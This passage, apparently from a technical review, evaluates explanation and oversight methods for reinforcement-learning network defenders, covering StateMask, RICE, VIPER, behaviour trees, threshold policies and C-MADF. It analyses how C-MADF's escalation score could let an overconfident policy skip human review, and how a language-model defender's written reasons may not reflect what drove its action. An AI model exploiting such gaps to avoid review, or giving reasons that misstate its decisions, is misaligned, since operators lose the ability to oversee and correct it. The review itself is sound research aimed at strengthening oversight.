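The original StateMask objective has this problem too, since replacing one useless action with another changes nothing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful action and a helpful one in the same episode can offset each other. Replacing both may then leave the return unchanged, so the objective can miss them. The researchers also tried maximising the return directly, much as RICE later did, and found that this gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents, which are the agents a developer is most likely to need explained.

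### Testing whether the steps matter

Both papers test faithfulness by making the agent act at random on the steps rated most important. The tester selects a run of consecutive critical steps, replays the episode up to that point, substitutes random actions and then lets the agent finish normally. The score is

F = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the number of randomised steps and L is the length of the episode. Suppose that random actions on 10 turns of a 100-turn episode cost 20 points out of a possible 100. The score is log 2, or about 0.69. If it took 20 turns to do the same damage, the score would be zero.

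Cheng and colleagues ran this test on 500 episodes for each of eight tasks, including CAGE 2, and repeated it three times. In every task, both versions of the mask chose steps that scored higher than random steps, and the two versions scored about the same. The paper shows the CAGE 2 scores only in a chart.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, ran a similar test on attackers in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator in which an attacker learns to spread through a network. AIRS trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from its sequence of states, and uses the weight the model gives each state as a measure of that state's importance. On both networks tested, randomising the step AIRS rated most important changed the reward more than randomising the top step chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or by the method of Huang and colleagues, although the difference was small on one network. A summary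 built from Q-values may therefore leave out the steps that most affected an episode's outcome.

These tests favour the mask, because it was trained with the same kind of random action replacement that they use. A random action is also an odd comparison for an operator, who wants to know whether Restore was better than Remove or a closer inspection. A step can be highly critical even if all three actions would have worked equally well.

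Knowing an agent's critical steps could also help an attacker. When Cheng and colleagues interfered with the 10% of steps that StateMask rated most important, a Pong agent's win rate fell by 84.9 percentage points. It fell by 36.2 points when they instead chose steps by the gap between the best and average Q-values. A security team should therefore restrict access to any record of its defender's critical steps.

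### Retraining the winning CAGE 2 defender

RICE uses critical steps as starting points for further training. Each practice episode begins either at the simulator's normal start or at the most critical state found in a run of the existing policy. For CAGE 2, RICE used each starting point half the time. PPO then updates the policy, with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to Cardiff University's winning entry, playing against B-line. They report the return as the sum of the average results for episodes of 30, 50 and 100 turns, so it is not comparable with the 100-turn results given earlier.

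| Further training | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −23.64 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary PPO | −23.58 | 0.37 |
| Jump-start reinforcement learning | −22.97 | 0.57 |
| From critical steps only | −26.98 | 0.84 |
| RICE with random steps | −25.94 | 2.34 |
| RICE with StateMask's critical steps | −20.07 | 1.33 |
| RICE with its own critical steps | −20.02 | 0.32 |

In jump-start reinforcement learning, the old policy guides the practice episodes of a new one. The StateMask paper proposed training only from critical steps.

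RICE reduced the defender's losses by 3.6 points, or 15%. The most informative comparison is between extra training with the critical steps the mask picked and extra training with random steps, because only the choice of steps differs. Training with random steps left the defender 5.9 points worse off than training with critical ones, and worse off than before the extra training. This is good evidence that the mask found states where practice was unusually useful.

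The retraining method mattered just as much. A method that started every episode from a critical step used the same explanation as RICE but ended 7.0 points lower. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and illustrate it with an agent that alters malware to evade a detector. After training only from critical states, the agent succeeded in 50.8% of tests that began in those states but in 36.2% of tests that began normally, hardly better than the original 33.8%. Poor results after retraining therefore do not prove that an explanation was wrong.

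For CAGE 2, the paper compares RICE's steps only with random steps and StateMask's. A much simpler rule, such as restarting at the first exploit alert on a server, might have worked just as well. The paper reports no results against Meander and no counts of intrusions, disruptions or Restores. The retrained defender could have gained its 3.6 points by stopping intruders sooner or by exploiting the reward more effectively.

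Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for RICE. They show that the retrained policy falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount proportional to

ε / (1 − γ)² × max [ d*(s) / d(s) ]

Here ε limits how much the policy could still gain, on average, by improving a single action. The last term compares how often the best policy visits each state, d*(s), with how often the critical starting points cover it, d(s). Choosing better starting points should make this ratio smaller. The proof assumes that a policy with a higher return always covers the best policy's states at least as well, which was checked only in a two-state example. The overall limit is also very loose. When γ is 0.99, the factor 1 / (1 − γ)² is 10,000, so lowering the limit does not guarantee a better defender.

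RICE depends on the original policy already reaching most of the states that matter. Its explanations were of no use in a driving game where the agent had barely left its starting point. A defender that had never learned to protect the operational subnet could have the same problem.

Each mask explains one trained policy, so retraining the defender also means repeating the computation to produce a new mask. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) lists the computation required as one of StateMask's limitations, along with poor support for agents that work together, as they do in CAGE 4. StateMask can explain such agents only one at a time, with a separate mask for each.

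### Whether people can use critical steps

The retraining algorithm requires only a state to restart from, not an explanation of why the defender acted as it did, so a developer could get the full benefit of RICE without looking at any of the critical steps. An operator who learns that turn 37 was critical still has to work out which alert led to the action and whether a milder response would have been enough.

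Cheng and colleagues point out that the agent may already be taking the best action at a critical step, so more practice there adds little. An auditor who reviewed only the steps rated most critical could spend most of the time confirming good decisions.

In the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues showed 41 participants videos of a simulated penalty shootout, with critical steps highlighted by four methods, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Of the participants, 71% chose StateMask when the agent was close to optimal and 59% when it was weaker. Most already knew something about explainable reinforcement learning, and 29% were experts or had published on it. The study measured participants' preferences and did not ask them to find mistakes.

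Critical steps have helped developers debug rewards. In the malware task, Cheng and colleagues noticed that the agent repeatedly compressed the same file and received a similar reward each time, although the mask rated only the first attempt as important. They found that the reward compared each new version of the malware with the original instead of the previous version. They corrected this and increased the intermediate rewards. A newly trained agent then evaded the detector 72.0% of the time, up from 42.2%. Retraining with RICE under the faulty reward had reached only 57.5%.

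Yu and colleagues used AIRS to find two bugs in CyberBattleSim's reward, which Microsoft acknowledged. They had invented the explanation method themselves, and they had a simulator and plenty of time. This is encouraging for developers of defenders, since a faulty reward can produce thousands of bad decisions. It is much weaker evidence that explanations would help an operator who has a minute to judge one Restore action.

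### Monitoring an attacker during training

Goel and colleagues look for problems while an agent is still learning. They trained attackers in CyberBattleSim on networks of 12 to 500 nodes and tracked several internal signals, including three that a developer could also record for a defender.

Policy entropy is high when the agent is still trying many actions and zero when it always chooses the same one.

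The gap between the top two action scores measures how strongly the policy prefers its first choice:

g = z₁ − z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest raw scores. In a PPO policy, a gap of 0.1 makes the top action about 1.1 times as likely as the next, and a gap of 5 makes it about 148 times as likely.

The temporal-difference error measures how far a new estimate of an action's value differs from the old one:

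δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose an attacking agent expects 20 points from an exploit, but receives 10 points immediately and reaches a state where it values the best action at 50. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, the temporal-difference error is 10 + 0.95 × 50 − 20 = 37.5. Errors that stay large mean the agent's estimates have not settled.

In the 500-node network, a PPO attacker appeared to learn normally for the first 18 episodes. Its entropy was high, the gap was near zero and its reward was improving, though unevenly. Between episodes 19 and 25, the entropy fell almost to zero and the gap rose sharply. The reward fell only afterwards and did not recover. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the attacker's preferred action was to connect to Git, a service that stores source code.

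A developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop at episode 25. But the paper gives no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. Goel and colleagues also describe the sequence as causal, although the order of events alone does not prove causation. They could have tested this by forcing the policy to keep exploring from episode 19 and checking whether the reward still fell.

Low entropy can also be a sign of success, because an agent that has found the best action should usually choose it. Goel and colleagues interpret sharply separated action scores as collapse in the 500-node network, but as progress towards an effective strategy elsewhere in the paper. A developer would need to tell these cases apart before the reward falls.

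Their evidence on temporal-difference error is stronger, because they caused the disruption themselves. During training on the 12-node network, they twice disabled the attacker's best action. The first time, the error rose about sevenfold while the reward dipped only briefly. In a separate run, compromised machines had a 30% chance of being cleaned automatically. The error then stayed high, and the reward fell to 60–70% of its normal level. The error therefore responds to changes in the network, including one that barely affected the reward. But the attacker recovered from the disabled actions without help, so a developer who reacted to the rise in error would have gained little.

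### Why prioritised replay made learning worse

Deep Q-learning stores past experiences and trains on samples of them. Prioritised experience replay selects surprising experiences more often, in the hope of learning faster. Goel and colleagues used the probability

P(i) = pᵢ^0.6 / Σ pⱼ^0.6

where pᵢ is the size of the experience's temporal-difference error plus 0.01. If one experience has 32 times the priority of another, the algorithm replays it 8 times as often.

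In the 100-node and 500-node networks, learning was less stable and the final reward was lower with this method than with ordinary deep Q-learning. Temporal-difference errors also stayed high for longer. Goel and colleagues conclude that the algorithm kept replaying surprising experiences after they had stopped being useful.

The lower reward shows that prioritised replay did not help with these settings, but the reason is less certain. If the average error was calculated from replayed experiences, prioritised replay would raise it simply by selecting experiences with large errors. A developer could test the proposed explanation by deleting old experiences sooner, or by reducing the exponent from 0.6, and checking whether the reward improves.

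### The comparison with SHAP, LIME and CODEX

Goel and colleagues then compared their framework with three established methods, using snapshots of an attacker at episodes 10 and 25. They gave each method an overall rating for how well it helps diagnose training.

| Method | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Their framework | Action scores spread from about −0.75 to 0.5 at episode 10 to about −7 to 7.5 at episode 25, with probing for Linux machines on top | High |
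| SHAP | Small, scattered values at episode 10; at episode 25, a strong positive value for earlier successful Linux probes | Low |
| LIME | Much the same as SHAP, plus an early signal from successful Windows probes | Low |
| CODEX-style clusters | Three groups of episodes: mostly failing, exploring and pursuing a goal | Moderate |

The comparison favours their own framework. They treated its action scores as the "behavioural ground truth" and interpreted the other methods' results against those scores. They applied SHAP and LIME only to the Linux probe, because their framework had identified it as the dominant action. The comparison therefore could not show whether another method had correctly found a different problem.

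The rating criteria were whether a method detects phase changes and instability and gives insight over time. These are the purposes of a tool that monitors training, whereas SHAP and LIME explain single decisions. Even so, their attributions both changed between episodes 10 and 25, in line with the action scores. Calculating and plotting SHAP values after every episode would probably reveal the same shift, though it would take more computation.

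The version of CODEX in this comparison is even further from the original method, which groups sentences that describe events. This version groups episodes by their total positive and negative attributions, so its rating is weak evidence of how the original would perform.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the methods work at different levels and are not directly comparable, and that they have not yet tested the framework with practitioners. The low, moderate and high ratings are therefore the researchers' judgements, not measurements of whether anyone diagnosed a fault.

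Here too, a fairer experiment would plant faults, such as a broken reward or too little exploration. It would give each developer one of the tools and measure how many faults they found and how quickly. One group should receive only ordinary plots of reward, entropy and error, to show whether the full framework adds anything beyond those plots.

### Applying these signals to defenders

Attackers and defenders should behave differently, which complicates Goel and colleagues' argument that their signals extend naturally to defenders. An attacker in CyberBattleSim earns rewards by taking over new machines, so endless repetition is usually a bad sign. But a defender on a quiet network can have low entropy because it is correctly choosing Sleep again and again.

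Researchers would therefore need to train many defenders, some with planted faults, and check whether the signals distinguish failing defenders from successful ones before the return falls. They should also act on the warnings during training and compare the resulting defenders with ones whose developers monitored only the return. The comparison should include intrusions and needless Restore actions, because a defender can earn a higher return despite both.

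Averaging entropy over all states could hide the faults that matter most. For example, a defender might learn to ignore intruders on one server but behave normally everywhere else. If that server accounts for only a few turns in each episode, the average would hardly change. A developer would be more likely to notice the fault by calculating entropy separately for each server, using only the turns when it raises an exploit alert.

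Training records are of little use to an operator deciding whether to approve a Restore action on turn 40. A live system could show the gap between the top two action scores, so the operator could see whether the defender had nearly chosen a different action. But if the policy had collapsed during training, the gap would be large even when the action was wrong, and the operator might take it as a reason to approve.

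## Benchmark tests of defenders designed to be readable

The main advantage of a defender's readable rules for an auditor is that they also cover situations missing from the log. If the policy is a decision tree, the auditor can follow its branches to see how it would respond to an intruder on any server, even one that no attacker has reached.

A readable defender may earn a lower return than an opaque one, but a small difference in return is weak evidence that one is better. In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues found that the returns of two identical policies could differ by up to 14.9 points on the same test episodes. When they retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its published training code, the average returns ranged from about −190 to −317. A fair comparison therefore needs several training runs of both policies.

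### Decision trees copied from a neural network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a neural network. Simply fitting a tree to the network's past decisions works badly, because the tree's small mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited. VIPER avoids this by collecting examples from the tree's own episodes:

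1. The network plays the first round of episodes, and the latest tree plays each later round.
2. The network labels every visited state with the action it would have taken.
3. VIPER adds these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a sample that favours important states and fits a new tree to it.
5. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

The importance of a state is

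w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V and Q are the network's value functions. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips. The weighting keeps trees small. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
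|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees lost no return, and the fourth lost about 4%. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees could be smaller and perform just as well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that these trees perform poorly when they approximate the original network badly.

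To understand one decision, an operator follows a single path through the tree, with at most 16 tests in the Pong trees that Bastani and colleagues compared. An auditor who wants to understand the whole policy has to read every path, and a tree with 769 nodes has 385 of them.

Software can check a tree more thoroughly than a person can. The 31-node tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver that searched all the permitted starting positions found one from which the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found where the tree was choosing a clearly poor action, added a node with a safer one, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network handled that position correctly, so the fault came from copying the network into a tree.

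People used a readable policy to find and fix a bad decision that was not apparent from the return. The proof required an exact model of the game, which nobody has for a live computer network. But a simpler check needs only the tree. For example, software could list every path on which the attacker has administrator access to the operational server and the defender chooses Sleep.

Bastani and colleagues did not test VIPER on network defence, so their results do not show how much return a tree would lose in CAGE 2. The tree in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* was only a partial copy, so it does not show this either. VIPER's weighting could also undersample states that the defender misjudges. In the earlier example of a defender that ignores an intruder on server B, the gap was 1.1 on server B and 15 on server A, so VIPER would sample the server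 B state about a fourteenth as often as the server A state. At best, the tree would learn to copy the mistake. Even so, if the tree runs the defence, an auditor can follow its path for server B and see that it ends in a decoy instead of a Restore.

A policy can also be readable because someone wrote it by hand. The cyber-range study tested a handwritten policy on 37 virtual machines during a two-hour automated attack. The policy responded to every alert, which blocked the attacker but took too many machines out of service. One of the learned defenders consistently had a lower combined cost from intrusions and disruption.

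### Using extracted rules to find weaknesses

A partial set of rules can be useful even if the neural network still controls the agent. Tappler and colleagues extract rules from an agent and extend them to similar situations. For example, if a Pac-Man agent has learned to go north in one situation, it should go south in the mirror image. They then force the agent to follow the extended rule. If its return rises, the agent had not learned the equivalent move in the mirrored situation.

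They found weaknesses this way in 11 game and driving environments, but did not test network defence. In the server B example, a developer could extract the rule "restore server A when the attacker has administrator access", extend it to server B and rerun the simulator. A higher return would expose the missed intrusion. The developer has to know which hosts are comparable, because a rule for a server may be wasteful on a user machine.

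### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree divides a task into named steps and sets the order in which a program tries them. On each turn, the program starts at the root and works through the branches. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a fallback node tries its children until one succeeds.

*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) presents a CAGE 2 defender built as a behavior tree whose root is a sequence with only seven children. The first checks whether the defender needs a new strategy and selects one if so. The second chooses between inspecting the network, placing a decoy and removing the attacker. The other five carry out that choice.

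A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions, found this structure in an abstract game about containing a fire on a ten-node graph. The algorithm's scoring favoured small trees. The best tree scored −19.45, the same as one an expert designed by hand.

An operator could probably learn the seven branches in a few minutes, but neural networks make the important choices inside them. One network reads the last five observations and predicts whether the attacker is B-line or Meander. A PPO policy trained against that attacker then chooses the action. The tree can show that the defender has switched to its B-line policy and decided to restore a server, but not why it chose that server.

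Potteiger and colleagues tested the defender against an attacker that begins as Meander and switches to B-line between turns 10 and 30.

| Defender | Average return |
|---|---|
| Cardiff University's winning entry, which identifies the attacker once | −32.03 |
| Behaviour tree that predicts the switch | −19.56 |
| Behaviour tree that is told about the switch | −17.84 |

The behaviour tree cut the loss by 39%, but this came from rechecking the attacker's identity during the episode. Cardiff's defender might have improved just as much with the same predictor and no tree, but the researchers did not test this. Against attackers that kept one strategy, the behaviour tree did slightly worse than Cardiff's entry. The researchers attribute this to the overhead of running the tree. However, CybORG counts turns rather than computing time, so a difference in training seems more likely. The results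 suggest that a readable outer structure reduces return only slightly, but not that it improves the defence.

The tree could help an operator catch one kind of mistake. If it shows the B-line strategy while alerts are appearing on every user machine, the operator has a reason to object. Potteiger and colleagues did not test this with people. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos later wrote in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) that these defenders still need monitoring at every step so that experts can deal with unexpected behaviour.

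### Threshold policies

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, derive a much smaller policy by simplifying the task. Their defender can take up to three measures, in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, block suspicious addresses and close the gateway to all outside traffic. At each step, it decides only whether to take the next measure or wait, which makes the task an optimal stopping problem.

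The defender holds a belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way, and updates it from counts of alerts and login attempts. In the model, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting on each step. If b starts at 0% and the alerts on each of the next three steps are 20 times as likely during an intrusion as at other times, b rises to 17%, then 81%, then 99%.

Hammar and Stadler proved that if there is only one measure, an optimal defender can follow a single rule:

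act if b ≥ α

Here α is a fixed threshold. If there are L measures, the thresholds satisfy

α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α_L

where the subscript is the number of measures left. The defender therefore takes the first, mildest measure at a lower belief and closes the gateway only when it is more certain. The proof for several measures assumes, roughly, that a higher number of alerts is always stronger evidence of an intrusion.

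The defender should wait for good evidence because a false alarm loses it many points. With one measure, it gains a point for each step of normal service and loses a net 9 points for each step of an intrusion. If it acts on a false alarm, it ends the service and gives up about 100 future points, because an intrusion takes 100 steps to start on average. If the threshold were 75%, the defender in the example would act after the second step of alerts.

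The test used an emulated network with 31 components. The threshold algorithm learned only the one to three thresholds that define its policy, while PPO could learn any policy. Both came close to the best possible return within an hour of training, and the threshold algorithm got there faster. Restricting the policy to thresholds therefore reduced the return very little in this task. The threshold policy prevented nearly all intrusions, although it was more likely to act too early against the two stealthier attackers.

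An auditor can check such a policy by comparing two numbers, the belief and the threshold. The auditor also has to check the alert rates that determine the belief, which Hammar and Stadler measured in their emulated network. If a new sensor produces more false alarms than they measured, the defender will overestimate the chance of an intrusion and shut down needlessly, even though it applied its rule correctly.

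The method is also hard to transfer to CAGE 2, where the defender must choose among 145 actions. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their defender learns when to act but not what to do, and that their attackers follow fixed plans.

### How C-MADF restricts a defender

In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) combine readable restrictions with neural networks and a rule for calling in a person. Their system, C-MADF, first learns a causal graph from past security records. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are statistically independent after accounting for a few others. Finally, it works out the direction of the remaining links where it can.

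C-MADF uses the graph to build a roadmap of investigation stages, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution. It permits a move between stages only if a predefined scheme allows the move and the causal prerequisites are met. For example, it can't go directly from the initial alert to "threat mitigated". An operator can read these restrictions in advance. They ensure only that C-MADF gathers evidence before it acts, and don't guarantee that the evidence is good.

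Zhang and colleagues prove that if each move has at most a probability ρ of following a false causal link, the expected number of such moves in T steps is at most ρT. If ρ is 2% and T is 50, the bound is one such move on average. The proof does not establish how large ρ is on a real network, where an attacker may have tampered with the records.

Two policies then choose among the permitted actions. The Blue policy earns rewards mainly for stopping threats. The Red policy, which is an internal critic here and not the attacker, earns them mainly for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. If their preferences differ by more than a set amount, C-MADF refers the decision to a person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two policies, which have the same network design, may share blind spots. If both mistake a routine backup for data theft, they will agree, and this check will not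 catch the error.

### Testing the escalation score

C-MADF also refers a decision to a person when its Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS) is too low:

ETS = w₁ Clarity + w₂ Completeness + w₃ Confidence

The weights add up to 1, and each component combines three measures.

| Component | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Clarity | attributions concentrated on a few inputs; Q-values that change almost linearly near the current state; a ranking of actions that survives small changes to the input |
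| Completeness | many similar states in the training data; varied actions in nearby states; diverse attributions |
| Confidence | a large gap between the top two actions; consistent repeated estimates of the Q-value; agreement between Blue and Red |

Some of these measures conflict. Clarity increases when the ranking of actions is stable, but completeness increases when actions vary in almost the same states. Clarity also increases when attributions focus on a few inputs, while completeness increases when they are diverse. The published formula for the action measure uses variety in the current policy, but elsewhere the paper describes it as the variety of actions recorded in similar past states. The latter version is easier to defend because a system that has tried several responses has more information about their effects.

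An overconfident policy can still get a high score. Suppose that all nine measures have equal weight and that Blue always isolates the same healthy machine. Blue gets full marks for a stable ranking and a large gap between actions. If Red agrees and the repeated estimates are consistent, it gets full marks on those two measures as well. It scores zero for varied actions. If the other four measures average 0.8, the total is 0.80. In the paper's illustration, C-MADF goes ahead without a person at a score of 0.82.

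The variety measure does little to correct this. A more careful policy might be evenly split between isolating the machine and gathering more evidence. With C-MADF's 18 actions, it would score only 0.24 for variety and zero for the gap between the top two actions. The careful decision could therefore be sent to a person while the overconfident one goes ahead without review.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights by matching the score to a reliability target for each test scenario. The target reflects whether the action was correct according to the dataset's labels and consistent with the causal graph, and whether the policy's output was stable. Correctness is a sensible target, but stability is already part of the score. The published calibration also adjusts only the weights of the three components, so it cannot remove a conflict between the measures inside them.

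They report that ETS is high when causal support is strong and the two policies agree. This is partly true by construction, since agreement is one of the inputs to the score. The results include no ETS values or escalation rate, so a security team cannot tell how often C-MADF would interrupt an operator. A more useful result would be the share of wrong decisions that the score let through.

The published procedure also lists the step to "simulate or execute" the action before the step that calculates the score. According to the text, disagreement between the policies suspends automatic execution, but a developer who followed the listed steps could isolate a machine before consulting the operator.

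Zhang and colleagues' evaluation involved no human participants. They recommend that future studies measure how long operators take to decide, how often they override the system and how much mental effort it requires. The score measures the system's internal consistency and its accuracy on labelled data, not whether it helps an operator catch a bad decision.

### What C-MADF's false-positive rate measures

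Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. They compared C-MADF with three intrusion detectors and removed parts of it to see how much each contributed.

| System | False-positive rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| DUGAT-LSTM | 11.2% | 90.5% |
| BiLSTM | 9.7% | 91.5% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 8.4% | 94.1% |
| C-MADF | 1.8% | 96.1% |
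| C-MADF without the causal graph | 59.4% | 95.9% |
| C-MADF without Red | 21.2% | 96.3% |
| C-MADF without Blue | 25.1% | 97.2% |

C-MADF had far fewer false positives than the other detectors and caught more attacks. The causal graph made the largest difference. The paper credits Blue with keeping the system sensitive to attacks, but without Blue, C-MADF detected slightly more attacks and produced more false positives.

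These results measure whether the system labelled recorded traffic correctly, not how well a sequence of actions contained an attacker, so they cannot be compared with returns in CAGE 2. None of the three competitors is a reinforcement-learning defender.

The published rates also imply that about 85% of the test samples were attacks, while most traffic on a normal network is harmless. If 100 of 10,000 samples were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, C-MADF would flag 96 attacks and 178 harmless samples. XGBoost would flag 94 attacks and 832 harmless samples. C-MADF would still be much better, but about two thirds of its alarms would be false, and an operator would need a way to recognise them.

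### Written reasons from language models

A defender built on a large language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "restore this server because it raised an exploit alert two turns ago". Operators can read such a sentence more easily than a decision tree, but unlike the tree, it is not the policy that selects the action. The model's neural network produces both the reason and the action, and a plausible reason may have had little effect on the choice, even if the model wrote the reason first.

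Developers can test a stated reason by changing the evidence it mentions. In this example, they would delete the exploit alert, leave the rest of the observation unchanged and run the model many times. If the model restores the server just as often, the alert was not necessary for the decision. They should also change details that the reason leaves out, such as the order in which the observation lists the hosts. If that changes the action, the explanation omitted a cause.

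Comparing a language-model defender's return with that of a reinforcement-learning defender also requires care. In CAGE 4, a language model without the busy check that KEEP and H-MARL use could lose points for Restore orders that never run, so its score would understate the quality of its decisions. Rice and colleagues examined five published tables that compare new defenders or attackers with KEEP and H-MARL, and none gave enough detail to make the numbers comparable. Discarded orders could also mislead an auditor reading the model's reasons, because the model may argue well for restoring a server even when the simulator never carried out the order.

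## Experiments on whether people can judge reinforcement-learning agents

Readable rules and faithful attributions are useful to an auditor only if they help people judge an agent better. Few researchers have tested whether they do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study. Most of the experiments use games, and participants rarely have to catch a bad decision.

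### What experiments measure

Experiments on explanations measure five different things:

- Satisfaction is how much participants like an explanation, usually on a five-point scale.
- Trust is how willing they are to rely on the agent. Researchers measure it with ratings or by asking which agent participants would choose to act for them.
- Prediction is whether they can say what the agent will do next.
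- Comparison is whether they can tell which of two agents performs better.
- Detection is whether they can recognise a faulty decision or a faulty agent.

An auditor needs detection, and the other four are poor substitutes. Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. People can also predict a mistake without recognising it as one. If a defender always ignores an intruder on a certain server, an operator who knows this habit will predict the next action correctly, but may assume that the defender has a good reason. Comparison concerns the whole policy, and the better of two defenders can still make the worst single decision. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that summaries from *HIGHLIGHTS*, the algorithm that selects clips of important moments, can look similar for agents of very different ability if the agents behave alike in the states shown.

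Detection requires two numbers:

share of bad decisions caught = bad decisions overturned / all bad decisions

share of good decisions wrongly overturned = good decisions overturned / all good decisions

Reviewers' scores for catching bad decisions and for leaving good ones in place are each easy to improve alone, because a reviewer can catch every bad decision by overturning everything, or keep every good one by approving everything.

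### A review of 1,000 decisions

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a defender makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are bad. A reviewer approves or overturns each decision without explanations, then reviews a similar set with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions caught, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 8 (40%) |
| Good decisions wrongly overturned, out of 980 | 49 (5%) | about 20 (2%) |
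| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 941 | about 968 |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 96.8% |

Accuracy rises by 2.7 percentage points even though the reviewer misses two more bad decisions, because 98% of the decisions are good and accuracy mostly depends on how many of those the reviewer approves. A reviewer who approved everything would catch no bad decisions but still score 98%, higher than either result in the table.

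With explanations, the reviewer overturns about 29 fewer good decisions and misses two more bad ones. Explanations therefore help overall only if a missed bad decision does less than about 15 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned good one. In CAGE 2, a missed mistake that led to two turns of disruption on the operational server would do more harm than 15 needless Restores.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, helps to show why the reviewer catches less. It separates the ability to tell good decisions from bad ones from the willingness to object. The usual measure of ability is

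d′ = z(share of bad decisions overturned) − z(share of good decisions overturned)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. In the example, d′ rises from 1.64 to 1.80. The reviewer has become slightly better at telling the decisions apart but more reluctant to object. If the reviewer objected as readily as before and again overturned 5% of good decisions, the same ability would catch about 56% of the bad ones. A security team with these results should therefore change the instructions to reviewers before it abandons the explanations.

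Experiments also have to be larger when mistakes are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, researchers would need nearly 400 bad decisions in each condition, even if every review were independent. If two in every hundred decisions were bad, participants would have to review almost 20,000 decisions per condition. Researchers usually plant far more mistakes than a real system would make, which may keep participants unusually alert.

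### Measuring reliance on advice

A reviewer can agree with a defender because the defender is right or because agreeing is easy. To distinguish the two, an experiment has to record the person's own judgement first, then show the agent's advice and record the final judgement. Appropriate reliance then has two measures:

- The rate of switching to correct advice counts only cases where the person was wrong at first and the agent was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person adopts the agent's answer.
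- The rate of keeping a correct judgement counts only cases where the person was right at first and the agent was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person resists the advice.

An operator who always accepts the defender's choice scores 100% on switching and 0% on keeping. A useful explanation should raise both rates. An explanation that raises switching but lowers keeping has mainly made the defender more persuasive, which increases over-reliance.

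The main game experiments report neither rate, because their participants described, predicted or compared agents and did not receive advice they could accept or reject.

### Describing an agent and predicting its actions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people with no training in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent must attack one of four areas of a map. Participants predicted the agent's attack in 14 situations, and after each prediction they saw what it did. Three groups also saw saliency maps (which highlight the inputs that influence the agent), reward bars, or both, while a fourth group saw no explanation.

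Reward bars divide a Q-value by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Each Q_c is the agent's estimate for one type of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly ones. Comparing the bars for two actions shows which expected gains and losses led the agent to prefer one.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), and the difference between the groups accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. Reward bars had a clearer effect than saliency maps. Across all participants, seeing the bars accounted for about 5% of the variation, while seeing the maps accounted for 2%, which was not significant at the 0.05 level.

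In three situations, however, the people with both explanations made the least accurate predictions and the control group made the most accurate. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, while people in the control group could use a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although participants had eight minutes for most situations. An operator with only a minute to approve a Restore would have much more trouble with that much information.

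The agent also wrongly expected large penalties for hurting its allies even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random during training. Only eight participants mentioned this fault, all of whom had seen reward bars. Anderson and colleagues had not asked anyone to look for faults, so more participants could probably have found it.

Reward bars would suit CAGE 2, whose reward is already a sum of separate terms. If a defender ignored an intruder on a server next to the operational one, and its bar for expected disruption was close to zero, an operator who knows the network could see that the forecast was wrong without understanding the neural network that produced it. The developer would have to train the defender to estimate each term separately. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports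 that training an agent this way did not reduce its reward in a driving game.

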